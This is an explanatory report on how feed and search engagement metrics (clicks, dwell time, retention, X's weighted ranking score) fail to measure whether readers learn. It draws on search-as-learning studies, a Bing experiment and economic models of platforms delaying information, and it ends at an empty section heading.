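# Engagement metrics and the problem of measuring whether readers learn

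## What engagement metrics record and what readers take away

Engagement metrics count or predict what people do with content, such as clicks, likes, shares, comments and seconds of viewing. Social media feeds, video services and news apps use them to choose what to show next. A related metric, retention, measures whether a reader comes back to the service within a set period, such as the next day. Both describe behaviour. Many people also read to find things out, and whether they succeed depends on what they come to believe, which a click does not record. Researchers and companies have proposed several ways to measure whether readers learn, each with its own weaknesses.

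### Two readers of one article

Suppose Ana and Ben both see an article in their feeds explaining that antibiotics don't help a common cold, because antibiotics act on bacteria and viruses cause colds. Ana was fairly sure that antibiotics shorten a cold, but she reads to the end and the explanation changes her mind. Ben has known this since school, but he also reads to the end because the article is well written. Both copy the link and send it to a relative, and both open the app again the next morning.

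The service's log now has identical entries for both readers, showing that each opened the content, stayed three minutes, reached the end, copied the link and came back within a day. Both are retained readers, meaning readers who stay or return whether or not their beliefs change. Only Ana is a changed reader, meaning one whose beliefs, knowledge or understanding differ because of the content.

### From a log of actions to a ranking

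A feed's recommender system, the software that picks and orders items for each person, starts from logs like these. Engineers train a model on the logs to predict how likely a given reader is to take each action on a new item. A formula combines those probabilities into one score, and the feed puts the items with the highest scores at the top. Meta's *Your Algorithm, Your Words* (2026) says that Facebook's ranking systems infer people's interests from the posts they like and comment on and from what they watch, "among thousands of other signals".

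The usual formula is a weighted sum:

score(reader, item) = Σₐ w(a) × P(a | reader, item)

Here P(a | reader, item) is the predicted probability that this reader will take action *a* on seeing the item, and w(a) is a constant the company picks for that action. If each action earned w(a) points, the sum would be the expected number of points from showing the item to this reader. The score is therefore a reward proxy, a measurable quantity that the system is built to increase in place of what its designers actually want.

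X, formerly Twitter, is the best public example, because it publishes much of the code for its default For You feed. In the accompanying notes, X describes the final score as a weighted combination of the engagements that its Phoenix model predicts. The company released a much fuller version on 13 August 2026. By then, outside researchers had trained and run the scoring system themselves, according to ETV Bharat's *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker* (2026). The August release included the weights but left out the systems that use the language model Grok to predict whether a post breaks the rules, as Kumari reported in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*.

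JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5* gives the most detailed account of the August code, which its writer read with AI help. For each request, X gathers a few thousand candidate posts, makes about sixty predictions for each post, multiplies each prediction by its weight and adds up the results. It keeps fifty posts and shows the reader 35. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* covers a newer release, from about the start of December 2026, and Mick also used an AI model to read the code. Both writers are outsiders, so individual figures could be wrong, but the argument here depends only on the score being a weighted sum of predictions.

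The table below applies five of Mick's weights to two posts competing for a place in Ana's feed. Post A is the article on antibiotics. Post B claims that doctors are hiding a simple antibiotic cure for colds. The probabilities are invented.

| Action | Weight | Probability for A | Points for A | Probability for B | Points for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click | 0.274 | 0.30 | 0.082 | 0.40 | 0.110 |
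| Click and stay 10 seconds or more | 0.385 | 0.20 | 0.077 | 0.20 | 0.077 |
| Like | 0.708 | 0.10 | 0.071 | 0.05 | 0.035 |
| Copy the link | 20 | 0.010 | 0.200 | 0.012 | 0.240 |
| Mark "not interested" | −55.72 | 0.002 | −0.111 | 0.003 | −0.167 |
| Score | | | 0.319 | | 0.295 |

The accurate post ranks first by a narrow margin because the model predicts that Ana is slightly more likely to dismiss post B. If that probability were 0.002 instead of 0.003, post B would score 0.351 and rank first. The table has no row for accuracy, so the scores would stay the same if the two posts exchanged texts and kept their probabilities.

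JOPR explains that these weights multiply the predicted probability that one particular viewer will act, and that the formula never counts the likes or reports a post has already collected. A claim that spread after the August release, that one report cancels 468 likes, is therefore wrong. It came from dividing the weight of a report (−234) by the weight of a like (then 0.5). Reports are also very rare, so their weight has to be large for a tiny probability to affect the ranking at all. Similarly, a large weight on copying links is partly a correction for how seldom people copy them, and is not a direct measure of how much X values the act.

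The weights also change often. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us*, on the company's first release of ranking code in 2023, noted that platforms adjust such numbers frequently and that Twitter had already changed its file once since publishing it. According to *What Can We Learn from Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, a like in that version counted for half a retweet, while a reply that drew a response from the tweet's author counted for 75 retweets. In the August 2026 figures in The Space Lab's *X Phoenix Algorithm 2026 Just Revealed What Gets Reach* (2026), a like still counts for half a repost, but a copied link now counts for 20 reposts. Since then, according to Mick's figures, the weight for a like has gone from 0.5 to 0.708 and the weight for "not interested" from −43.2 to −55.72.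 Years of tuning have changed which actions count and by how much, but have not added a term for what the reader believes afterwards.

Ranking involves more than the weighted sum. X marks down repeated posts by the same author and multiplies the scores of posts from strangers by 0.75. Mick reports that X now labels posts that fish for replies, and that its code describes such posts as getting no credit for predicted replies, though he could not confirm that this last rule is switched on. Meta now lets people type what they want to see more or less of. The label and the typed request both go beyond counting actions, but neither would help to tell Ana from Ben, because the label is a judgement about the post and the request records what someone would like to read.

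### Clicks, time and return visits

Services have changed which behaviour they reward over time, each time in response to a complaint about the previous measure. A click comes before any reading, so it mostly reflects the appeal of the headline. Time spent is recorded after the click and is harder to increase with a headline alone. Retention is measured over a longer period and shows whether readers thought the service was worth another visit.

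X has partly moved in this direction. Its August code gave each predicted second of viewing a weight of 0.004, so 125 seconds added as much as a like predicted with certainty. In October 2026 Elon Musk, who owns X, announced one model to predict viewing time more accurately and another to find posts that people read to the end. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* presented this as a move away from relying mainly on likes, reposts and replies. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* noted that X had not said how much the new models would count or that it would drop any existing signal. The later weights support the IBTimes UK account, since likes and shares still count and the weight for likes has risen. X has also added a bonus for clicks that lead to at least ten seconds of reading. Kahawatungu's *X Algorithm Update* and Mick both give this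 bonus as 0.385, but the Kahawatungu wording is so close to Mick's that it hardly counts as independent confirmation.

Retention matters most where readers pay by the month. Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, observe that subscription services have to maximise it, but that current recommender designs struggle with long-term outcomes. A like attaches to one post, whereas a visit on Tuesday could be partly due to any of the forty posts a reader saw on Monday, or to something unrelated, such as a dull commute. Services therefore tend to use quick signals such as likes alongside retention.

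Time spent is a better measure than clicks of whether people read an article, and retention may well be a better measure of whether they are glad they did. On time spent, IBTimes UK notes that a provocative claim or a heated argument can hold a reader's attention, just as a useful explanation can. Ana and Ben score the same on clicks, time spent and retention.

### What the reward can tell apart

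The epistemic effect of a piece of content is the change it causes in a reader's beliefs, knowledge or understanding. For a single claim, the effect can be expressed as a difference in probability. If Ana gives "antibiotics shorten a cold" a 10% probability after reading an article, but would still have given it 80% had she never seen the article, the effect on her is a fall of 70 percentage points. Ben gives the claim the same probability he would have given it without the article, so the effect on him is zero.

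Epistemic value is how good that change is. Ana's is good because the claim is false and she has moved towards the truth. The Brier score, a rule based on squared error, is one way to measure this. If an article had lowered her confidence in a true claim by the same 70 points, the effect would have been just as large, but its value would have been negative. Justified confidence and understanding matter as well as accuracy, because someone might reach the right answer about antibiotics through a bad argument and be no better able to judge the next claim about them.

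The table crosses what a behavioural reward sees with what happened to the reader's beliefs.

| | Better informed | Unchanged | Worse informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stayed or returned | Ana, who dropped a false belief. High reward | Ben, who enjoyed the piece. High reward | A reader who believes post B and comes back for more. High reward |
| Left | A reader who gets the answer and has no further need of the app. Low reward | A reader who scrolls past and closes the app. Low reward | A reader who takes in a false headline and goes elsewhere. Low reward |

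The reward differs between the upper and lower rows but is the same for every cell within a row. It also gets one comparison across the rows badly wrong, because it is higher for the reader whom post B misled than for the reader who got a correct answer and left satisfied.

This claim is about individual records. Across millions of readers, staying and learning might still be correlated. If people whose beliefs an article corrected returned more often than people it misled, return rates would be some evidence of learning. But they might instead return less often because they had got what they came for. The log can't show which is true because it doesn't record readers' beliefs.

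A better formula does not supply one either. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021) observe that people often engage with things they do not value, as when they reply in anger or watch addictive videos out of temptation. They replace the hand-picked weights with an estimate of the probability that a user values an item, given everything the user did with it. To tie "value" to something observable, they use an anchor, a strong signal whose meaning they are willing to assume. On Twitter this was the "See less often" button, and they assumed that nobody values a tweet on which they press it. Using data on millions of users, the model then learned that a retweet is better evidence of value than a reply, and a reply better than a click. This is a clear improvement on guessing the weights. But Ana and Ben did the same things and neither pressed the button,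 so the method assigns them the same probability. It also estimates whether they valued the article, which Ben did, rather than whether they learned from it.

This report uses three terms for what content does to people. Informing is changing a reader's beliefs by giving evidence or reasons that tend to make them more accurate. Persuasion is changing beliefs by communication, whether or not the new beliefs are more accurate. Informing is therefore one kind of persuasion, but post B persuades a credulous reader without informing them. Capture is holding a reader's attention without improving their beliefs or understanding. It is often harmless. The article captured Ben, for example, and he had a pleasant train journey. A reader who keeps coming back to post B's author and believes every word is both persuaded and captured.

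### Three separate questions

Saying that a feed left someone better informed means answering yes to three questions, and a person can answer any one of them correctly while knowing nothing about the other two.

Finding out whether a reader changed requires measuring their beliefs, ideally before and after the reading. If Ana and Ben were asked about antibiotics only afterwards, both would be right, but their answers would not show that one of them had just learned it.

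A before-and-after test can't show whether the content caused the change. If Ana also spoke to a pharmacist that afternoon, the test would attribute to the article what she learned from the pharmacist. To establish the cause, researchers would need to compare her with similar people who did not see the article, preferably because they were randomly assigned not to see it. Milli and colleagues mention that randomised tests are common on recommender systems, which routinely compare a new algorithm with a random baseline. The outcome in their data is what users did, so such tests could show whether content changed beliefs only if somebody also measured beliefs.

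An experiment could prove that post B shifts its readers' opinions by 20 points, but it wouldn't show that the shift is in the wrong direction. Recognizing that requires knowing whether antibiotics cure colds, which someone can look up in a textbook. A claim about next year's inflation can't be checked for a year, and many of the claims people argue about online have no agreed answer to check against.

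## Why behaviour does not show whether a reader learned

Ana and Ben were an extreme case because they behaved identically. In a large group of real readers, people who learned something probably behave at least a little differently from people who didn't, and a service might try to use that difference to tell them apart. How much it can infer depends on how much the two groups' behaviour differs.

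### What a return visit is worth as evidence

Let L mean that a reader learned something from an article, and let b be whatever the service recorded about that reader, from a single click to a month of logs. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, has this form when the probabilities are written as odds:

P(L | b) / P(not L | b) = [P(L) / P(not L)] × [P(b | L) / P(b | not L)]

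The left side is the odds that the reader learned, given the behaviour. The first bracket is the odds before taking the behaviour into account. The second bracket is the likelihood ratio, which compares how often learners and non-learners behave this way. If both groups do so equally often, the ratio is 1 and the odds do not change.

Suppose 1,000 people read an article and 200 of them learn something from it. Of the other 800, 40% come back the next day. The table shows what the service could infer from a return visit if learners came back more often than the others, equally often or less often. All the numbers are invented.

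| Share of learners who return | Returning learners | Other returning readers | Chance that a returning reader learned | Chance that an absent reader learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 90 | 320 | 22.0% | 18.6% |
| 40% | 80 | 320 | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 30% | 60 | 320 | 15.8% | 22.6% |

In the first row, the chance that a reader learned rises from 20% to about 22% after a return visit. The likelihood ratio is 45/40, or 1.125, and it would have to be 16 to raise the chance to 80%. In the last row, a return visit lowers the chance to about 16%, because some learners already have their answer and stay away. A service that rewarded return visits as a sign of learning would then favour readers who were less likely to have learned.

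The same limit applies to any reward computed from behaviour. If f(b) is the reward for a record b, the average reward for learners exceeds the average for everyone else by:

Σ_b f(b) × [P(b | L) − P(b | not L)]

Engineers choose f, but the brackets depend on how readers behave. When rewards run from 0 to 1, the largest gap any f can produce is half the sum of the brackets' absolute values, which statisticians call the total variation distance. If the service records only whether people return, the distance in the first row is 0.05, and changing the weights can't increase it.

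Having millions of readers doesn't help much either. A big service can measure its overall return rate very precisely, but that rate mixes three unknown quantities:

return rate = s × a + (1 − s) × c

Here s is the share of readers who learned, a is the return rate among learners and c is the return rate among the rest. The first row of the table gives an overall return rate of 41%, but the rate would be the same if nobody had learned anything and 41% of readers came back out of habit. Finding a and c requires testing what a sample of readers know.

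Even if a and c were known, teaching people would raise the return rate slowly. With the first row's figures, the share of readers who learn would have to double, from 20% to 40%, to raise the return rate from 41% to 42%. A notification that made every reader one percentage point more likely to open the app would have the same effect.

### Searches that end well without a click

In web search, less activity sometimes goes with a better result. Search engines traditionally treated a click on a result as a success and an abandoned query, one with no click, as a failure. But the results page often contains the answer, as Li, Huffman and Tokuda of Google pointed out in *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search* (2009). Someone who types "1 USD in GBP" can read the exchange rate at the top of the page and leave without clicking. The paper defines good abandonment as an abandoned query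 where the results page met the person's need, so they had no reason to click or search again.

To estimate how common this was, they sampled 3,600 abandoned queries from a week of Google's logs in autumn 2008, covering phones and PCs in the United States, China and Japan. They then judged whether an ideal results page could have answered each query by itself. These are the shares for which they said "yes" or "maybe":

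| | Phone | PC |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 54.8% | 31.8% |
| China | 49.8% | 23.3% |
| Japan | 32.3% | 19.0% |

The figures are upper bounds, since Google's actual page was often worse than the ideal one. The researchers judged that the actual pages clearly or possibly met the need in 70% of the answerable phone queries and 56% of the answerable PC queries. They couldn't ask the searchers, so the true rate of good abandonment is unknown. But many of the queries were for things like weather forecasts and phone numbers, where it is fairly easy to guess what the person wanted and see whether the page supplied it.

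Their definition of abandonment also required no further query within 24 hours. A satisfied searcher in this sample would therefore have counted as a failure on clicks and on any measure of return visits within a day.

An abandoned query was also more likely to mean that the user had found an answer on a phone than on a PC. Web pages were slow and awkward to open on a phone in 2008, and the researchers suggested that phone users chose queries that the results page could answer directly. Weather accounted for 18% of the answerable abandoned queries on Chinese phones and under 1% on Chinese PCs. A ranking formula with one fixed penalty for abandonment would therefore have been wrong for at least one of the two devices.

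The problem grew as search engines improved. *Detecting Good Abandonment in Mobile Search* (Williams et al., 2016) noted that most measures of search satisfaction relied on clicks and dwell time, the time a person spends on a page after clicking. But search companies were trying to satisfy phone users directly on the results page, which leaves no clicks or dwell time to measure.

### A fault that raised Bing's figures

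Activity can also rise because a service gets worse. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment at Microsoft's search engine Bing in which a bug gave one group of users very poor search results. Distinct queries per user rose by more than 10%, and revenue per user by more than 30%. Bing's executives had set share of all searches and revenue per search as two of their main long-term goals, so judged only by these goals, the bug looked like a large improvement.

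People who got bad results had to search again, and they clicked on more adverts because the adverts looked more useful by comparison. The researchers compared this to a shop that raises its prices and earns more for a while, but then loses customers to its competitors.

They went on to split the number of queries in a month into three factors:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

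A session starts with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. The first factor, the number of users, is fixed in an experiment because the experimenters decide how many go into each group. The third, queries per session, is hard to interpret. More queries can mean that people are struggling to find something, while fewer can mean that they found it quickly or gave up. Kohavi and colleagues therefore wanted queries per session to fall only when users had completed their task, but a query log does not directly record whether they had. They chose sessions per user as the number to increase, assuming that satisfied people come back more often. Sessions per user is a form of retention, and the table above shows why retention needs its own evidence.

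Bing had assigned users to the groups at random, so the bug caused the increases. Nobody tested what the users had learned, but the very poor search results probably didn't leave them better informed. A system rewarded for queries or revenue would have kept the bug.

### Tests before and after a search

The researchers at Google and Microsoft had to judge for themselves whether users got what they wanted. Researchers in the field of "search as learning" have instead tested people's knowledge before and after they search, and compared the improvement with the searchers' behaviour.

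One of the larger studies is *Predicting User Knowledge Gain in Informational Search Sessions* (Yu, Gadiraju and colleagues, 2018). The researchers gave each online worker one of 11 topics, such as tornadoes, carpenter bees or HIV. The workers first marked 10 to 45 statements as true, false or "I don't know". They then searched the web for as long as they liked and took a second test, with a possible bonus for accuracy. The researchers logged clicks, key presses and mouse movements throughout. After they removed people who had entered no queries, left the second test unfinished or given the same answer to everything, 468 remained. Average scores rose from about 41% to 59%, but around three in ten people did not improve.

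The table gives the correlation between several kinds of behaviour and the improvement in score. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that one quantity does not help predict the other with a straight line.

| Behaviour | Correlation with knowledge gain |
|---|---|
| Length of the session | −0.020 |
| Clicks on search results | −0.009 |
| Pages visited | −0.018 |
| Furthest scroll position | 0.142 |
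| Total active time on pages | 0.243 |
| Longest active time on one page | 0.306 |

Session length, clicks and pages visited, the measures closest to ordinary engagement metrics, had almost no relationship with learning. Active time on pages was more closely related to it, probably because it leaves out idle minutes and time spent looking through lists of results. The best measure still accounted for only about 9% of the variation in knowledge gain (0.306 squared).

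Yu and colleagues also trained models to sort the sessions into low, moderate and high gain. The best model used 66 features of behaviour and was right 47.5% of the time, compared with 38% for always guessing the largest group. Its predictions of high gain were correct about 43% of the time. A simpler model that used only the longest and the average active time per page was right 46.9% of the time, so the other features added little. The researchers took their results as evidence that behaviour can help to predict learning. That seems fair, but it helps only a little, and a service that used such a model to reward individual sessions would be wrong about more than half of them.

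What people knew beforehand mattered more. Scores on HIV rose from 66% to 72%, while scores on Orcas Island rose from 35% to 66%. People who searched for HIV learned far less but still knew more at the end. Across the study, the correlation between starting knowledge and gain was −0.65. Part of that is arithmetic, since the gain is the final score minus the first one and people with high scores have less room to improve. Even so, a service that can't measure what readers already know lacks one of the best predictors of how much they will learn.

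*Analyzing User Knowledge Gain in Informational Search Sessions on the Web*, a set of slides by Gadiraju, Yu and colleagues, reports similar results for 420 workers. Workers who spent more active time on pages again tended to gain more knowledge, as did those who wrote more complex queries. The two studies share several researchers, a recruitment site, a method and probably some data, so the second adds little independent support.

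These conditions were favourable for finding a link. The workers had a topic to learn, a test to prepare for and money at stake, whereas many people scrolling through a feed don't plan to learn anything. But the average session lasted under five minutes, which Yu and colleagues suggested may have weakened signals like the number of queries.

A more recent paper, *Unraveling the Impact of Visual Complexity on Search as Learning* (Gritz, Hoppe and Ewerth, 2025), covers longer search sessions. It uses data on 112 people who searched for about 26 minutes on average to learn how thunder and lightning form. They answered the same ten multiple-choice questions a week before searching and again straight afterwards. Their average score rose from 52% to 73%.

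The researchers tried to predict who had gained most from 11 features of people's queries, such as their number and length. They scored the predictions with F1, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, averaged over the groups. Predictions from the query features scored 35.5 out of 100, against 34.9 for random guesses that matched the size of each group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A model based on the pages people had visited, rather than their queries, scored 44.5. It compared the text of each page with ten facts about thunderstorms obtained from ChatGPT.

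In this study, what people read was a better guide to learning than how they searched. But the sample was small and mostly women in their early twenties, and everyone worked on the same topic. The query features also left out reading time, the best predictor in the earlier study. Longer sessions didn't make query counts a useful predictor, but they might make reading time more informative.

### Clicks made in doubt

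Reading time indicated learning best among people preparing for a test, who usually stayed on a page for a long time because they were studying it. In a feed or an online shop, people often stay for other reasons.

*Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) examines two states that users experience. Hesitation means being unsure, and making an extra mental effort, before deciding whether something is of interest. Tolerance occurs when curiosity leads someone into content they don't want and they continue even after realising it. For example, a viewer might click on a video whose title promises an answer, then wait three minutes for it with growing annoyance. The log records a click and three minutes of viewing, which most systems count as a success.

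Researchers surveyed 6,644 people, and then another 3,864, about concrete situations such as clicking on a product without buying it or speeding through a video. Nearly everyone reported hesitation, and tolerance regularly led to wasted time, frustration and loss of trust. Because surveys depend on people remembering and describing their behaviour accurately, the researchers also examined logs from shopping and short-video platforms, where more signs of tolerance were associated with lower activity.

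Zou and colleagues ran a randomised test on a video platform with millions of users. When the recommender stopped treating signs of tolerance as ordinary interest, next-day retention rose by up to 0.67%. This is good evidence that the platform had been misreading some clicks. It doesn't show that viewers learned more, because the test measured whether they came back, not what they knew. Zou and colleagues also cautioned that people sometimes return out of habit, compulsion or a lack of alternatives.

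Time spent on an item does not reliably indicate learning, because a frustrated viewer and an absorbed student can both spend a long time on it. A service that rewarded long stays in its feed based on the search study's correlation of 0.306 would be assuming that the mix of frustrated and absorbed users is the same in the feed as in search. Neither study supports that assumption, and a feed probably has a higher proportion of frustrated viewers.

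### What more detailed records could add

Better records of behaviour would fix some of these errors. Scroll position can show that a reader never reached the paragraph with the answer. Active time can exclude time when a phone was left on a table. The 2016 work on good abandonment also used touch gestures on phone screens, and its models were 75% accurate at identifying searchers who were satisfied without clicking, clearly better than with query and session data alone. These records help identify people who can't have learned from an item because they didn't read it, or who were satisfied without clicking.

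Combining weak signals from the same reader is less effective than it would be if the signals were independent, which they rarely are. In the invented example, a return visit had a likelihood ratio of 1.125. Twenty-four signals of that strength, each independent of the others among learners and among non-learners, would together raise the chance that a reader learned from 20% to about 81%. But someone who opens the app out of habit on Tuesday will probably open it on Wednesday for the same reason, so the second visit adds very little evidence. This lack of independence may also be why 66 features in the search study did hardly better than two.

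A service could test a small sample of its readers, then train a model to estimate from behaviour what everyone else had learned. This would improve on assuming that readers who spend longer learn more. The model would still need regular checking, because the link between behaviour and learning depends on the setting. For example, abandoned queries meant different things on phones and PCs in the same week of 2008, and a change to the feed could also change the link.

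It is harder to tell informed readers from misled ones. Suppose a model could detect without error, from scrolling and pauses, that a reader had changed their mind. If 12% of readers moved towards the truth and 8% moved away from it, a reader who had changed their mind would have a 60% chance of being better informed. More precise sensors wouldn't raise that figure if both groups read in the same way, which they may well do. A person surprised by a false claim can slow down, scroll back and send it to a friend, just like a person surprised by a true one.

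Some actions do depend directly on what a person believes, and answering a question is the clearest example. Suppose that 80% of readers who learn switch from a wrong answer before reading to a right one afterwards, and that 5% of readers who don't learn make the same switch by a lucky guess. The likelihood ratio is then 16, so one switched answer raises the probability that a reader learned from an initial 20% to 80%.

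## How a system that maximises attention uses information

A service also decides what its readers find out and how soon. Someone who sees the exchange rate at the top of a results page leaves straight away, so a service that earns money from attention has a reason to hold the answer back. But it can't withhold answers for ever, because readers who expect to learn nothing won't come. In economists' models, the service does best by supplying true information later than readers would like, and sometimes more of it than they want.

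### A reader with a decision to make

*Engagement Maximization* (Hébert and Zhong, 2026) models one platform and one reader, who wants information to help her make a decision. The platform chooses which signals she receives. She can stop at any moment and decide based on what she knows. Waiting takes time away from other things she has to do, and she can take in information only at a limited rate. The platform profits from her attention regardless of what she decides.

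The reader is rational. She knows how often useful signals arrive and how reliable they are, and she updates her beliefs using Bayes' rule. The platform doesn't lie to her, but it knows exactly what she wants and controls everything she sees.

Suppose Ana is choosing between two washing machines, one of which is much more reliable. She initially thinks each is equally likely to be the reliable one. The right choice is worth 1 to her and the wrong choice is worth −1, so a guess is worth 0 on average. Each unit of time she spends reading reduces her payoff by 2. These payoffs come from a worked example in an earlier draft, Hébert and Zhong (2022).

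Most of what Ana's feed shows her is no help with the choice. Occasionally it shows a review that recommends one machine and is right with probability p. The platform can make these reviews frequent and vague or rare and thorough. It can't make them both frequent and thorough, because Ana couldn't keep up. The model measures her uncertainty by its entropy:

H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

Entropy is 0.69 when the two machines are equally likely to be the good one and 0 when she is certain. Ana can reduce it by at most 1 per unit of time on average. If the platform uses all of this capacity, her average wait for a review equals the entropy that the review removes:

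average wait = H(0.5) − H(p)

Her expected gain from waiting for a review and following its advice is then:

expected gain = (2p − 1) − 2 × average wait

### Rarer and more precise signals

If Ana could choose p herself, she would raise it until more precision was no longer worth the time. A small increase in p raises the value of her decision by twice that increase, and raises her loss from waiting by 2 × ln(p / (1 − p)) times that increase. The two are equal when p / (1 − p) is e, or about 2.72, which makes p about 73%.

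The platform wants Ana to wait longer, so it makes the reviews rarer and more precise. Hébert and Zhong's example multiplies p / (1 − p) by four, which reduces her expected gain from about 0.24 to about 0.02. She still waits because the gain is positive. The other figures in the table follow from the formulas above.

| Reviews | Chance that Ana chooses correctly | Average wait | Value of the decision | Cost of waiting | Expected gain |
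|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's own choice | 73.1% | 0.11 | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Rarer and more precise | 91.6% | 0.40 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.02 |
| Best for the platform | 92.4% | 0.42 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |

If one unit of time were an hour, her average wait would rise from about 7 minutes to about 25.

If starting was worthwhile for Ana, so is continuing, because a useful review is just as likely to arrive in the next minute however long she has already waited. After half an hour without one, she still thinks the machines are equally likely to be good and still expects to wait another 25 minutes on average. About one reader in eleven would still be waiting after an hour.

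Ana's beliefs don't change while she waits, so the platform has captured her attention without informing her. She stays because she expects a useful review, which eventually comes. A platform can therefore capture attention without falsehood or outrage, by providing real information later and in more detail than the reader would have chosen.

This also complicates the idea of testing readers' beliefs. Ana's expected Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.20 with the reviews she would have chosen and 0.07 with the platform's. A test given when she leaves would correctly show that the platform's reviews left her better informed, but it would not show that the extra accuracy took about 19 minutes she would rather have spent on something else.

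### Why the reader gains nothing

The last row of the table is an example of a general result, which follows from two inequalities:

value of the information ≥ cost of the expected wait ≥ cost of the minimum time needed to take in that information

The first inequality holds because Ana would otherwise leave at once, and the second because she can't take in information faster than her capacity allows. A platform that profits from all the information she takes in increases the amount until both become equalities. The information is then worth only as much to Ana as the time she spends on it, so she is exactly as well off as if she had guessed at the start. Hébert and Zhong call the platform's method dilution, because it spreads one informative signal thinly over time.

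The 2022 draft points out that this is a wasteful way to fund information. If the platform could charge a fee, it would offer the reviews Ana would have chosen, because she would pay the most for those, up to 0.24 in the example. When it earns money from attention instead, it gains by taking more of her time, even though the extra precision is worth less to her than that time.

The platform can do this without committing to a plan in advance, as long as Ana stays as uncertain as she was at the start until a decisive signal arrives. If she became more certain, the remaining information would no longer be worth the wait and she would leave. If she became less certain, the information would be worth more to her and the platform would be tempted to slow it down.

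### More certainty than the reader wanted

Hébert and Zhong's other main result is that readers end up with more extreme beliefs than they would have chosen, where "extreme" means confident. Ana finishes about 92% sure instead of 73%, and about 92 of every 100 readers who are that sure are right. Hébert and Zhong loosely compare this to the "rabbit holes" that recommendation algorithms are said to lead people down. The comparison seems weak insofar as people worry about falsehoods in rabbit holes, since a rational reader who receives honest signals can't be systematically overconfident.

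The information Ana gets depends on what the platform earns money from. If it profits equally from all the information she takes in, it tells her only about washing machines, and in more depth than she wants. A celebrity story would use up as much of her capacity but give her no reason to stay. Hébert and Zhong call this pattern "narrow but deep".

They call the opposite case "broad but noisy". Here the platform profits only from attention to material that is irrelevant to Ana's decision, such as clicks on unrelated adverts. It gives her exactly the information about washing machines that she would have chosen, and uses up the rest of her patience on adverts that she can't easily tell apart from useful content. With the payoffs above, she again gains nothing. She leaves 73% sure, as she would have with only the information she chose, but after an average of 0.23 units of time instead of 0.11.

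### When the reader keeps some of the gain

The result that readers gain nothing depends on beliefs changing in sudden jumps. If Ana's confidence could only rise gradually, she would leave on reaching 73%, and the platform couldn't raise her confidence any further. Hébert and Zhong prove that in this gradual case, when there are only two possibilities, as with Ana's machines, the platform does best by giving readers the information they would have chosen, so Ana keeps her gain of 0.24. With more than two possibilities, the platform's interests and the reader's can diverge again. A long article that she can stop reading at any paragraph is probably closer to the gradual case than a feed with an occasional revealing post.

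Reaching complete certainty also has to take more of the reader's time than it is worth to her. It would take Ana 0.69 units of time on average, which she values at 1.39, while certainty is worth 1 to her. If she valued her time at only 1 per unit, she would wait for certainty and could gain 0.31. A platform that profited from the information she took in would then have nothing more to offer her, though one that earned money by the minute could still delay giving her the information.

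The result about extreme beliefs can fail in three cases: if information was never worth the reader's time, if she would have chosen certainty anyway, or if the platform's benefit from further information drops sharply at exactly the point where she would have stopped.

A real platform doesn't know exactly what its readers believe. *Getting the Agent to Wait* (2024) studies a related problem in which the reader's belief is private. Readers then get information faster but leave less certain than they would if the platform knew their beliefs.

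The model probably differs most from a real feed in leaving out competition. Ana's only alternative to the feed is to guess. If a consumer magazine offered her the reviews she would have chosen, the platform would have to leave her a gain of at least 0.24 or lose her. Her enjoyment of the feed is less of a problem, because the cost of waiting already subtracts it.

The model explains how rational people could spend a lot of time on a service yet feel they had gained little from it. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) attributes the same pattern to conflicts within each person's preferences.

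### Adverts and the timing of answers

In *Attention Capture*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2022) remove the limit on how fast readers can take in information. Ana would then want the truth immediately. She gains 1 from certainty and loses 2 per unit of time, so the platform can make her wait half a unit on average before she would rather guess. Hébert and Zhong also cover this case in their 2022 draft, and conclude that a platform rewarded for time can reveal the whole truth at a random moment and leave the reader with no gain.

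Koh and Sanguanmoo focus on when the platform reveals the truth. They show that it can do best by dividing time into blocks, which they compare to adverts. During an advert the reader learns nothing. When it ends, she either learns the truth or sees another advert, at which point she is indifferent between staying and leaving. She can't recover the time she has already spent, so she rationally considers only the time ahead, even though she might have been better off not starting.

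The best length for the blocks depends on how the platform values extra time. If each additional minute is worth less to it than the last, it can reveal the truth at a fixed moment, which for Ana would be after half a unit. If each additional minute is worth more, it does better with a constant chance of revealing the truth in each period, so that some readers leave early and others stay very long. Advertising may fall between these cases, since people often barely respond to the first few exposures, then respond strongly, and eventually stop responding. The best policy for that pattern combines both methods.

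If the platform promises to inform the reader at a fixed moment, it has an incentive to break the promise when that moment arrives and ask for another half unit of her time. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that it can remove this incentive by releasing some information along the way. The reader keeps that information and could use it to make a better decision if she left, so she is harder to hold.

Both papers predict the delay, but they differ on what readers believe at the end. Hébert and Zhong observe that related models without a limit on processing also predict rare, decisive signals and no gain for the reader. But readers in those models learn the whole truth, as they would have chosen to, so their final beliefs aren't distorted. The prediction that information comes late is therefore more robust than the prediction that readers end up more certain than they want to be.

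Both papers are theoretical, and neither tests its predictions on a real feed. The bug at Bing is loosely consistent with those predictions, since poor search results made people search more and click on more adverts. But the bug was an accident and doesn't show that a ranking system would learn to delay answers by itself. Zou and colleagues' viewers, who grew annoyed as they waited for an answer that a title had promised, somewhat resemble Ana. Yet retention rose when the platform stopped treating signs of such waiting as interest, which suggests that the real platform had much less accurate information about its users than the platform in the model does.

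A direct test would randomly vary how soon a feed gave readers an answer. Researchers would record how long readers stayed and what they believed when they left, and ask them whether the visit had been worth their time.

### What creators supply

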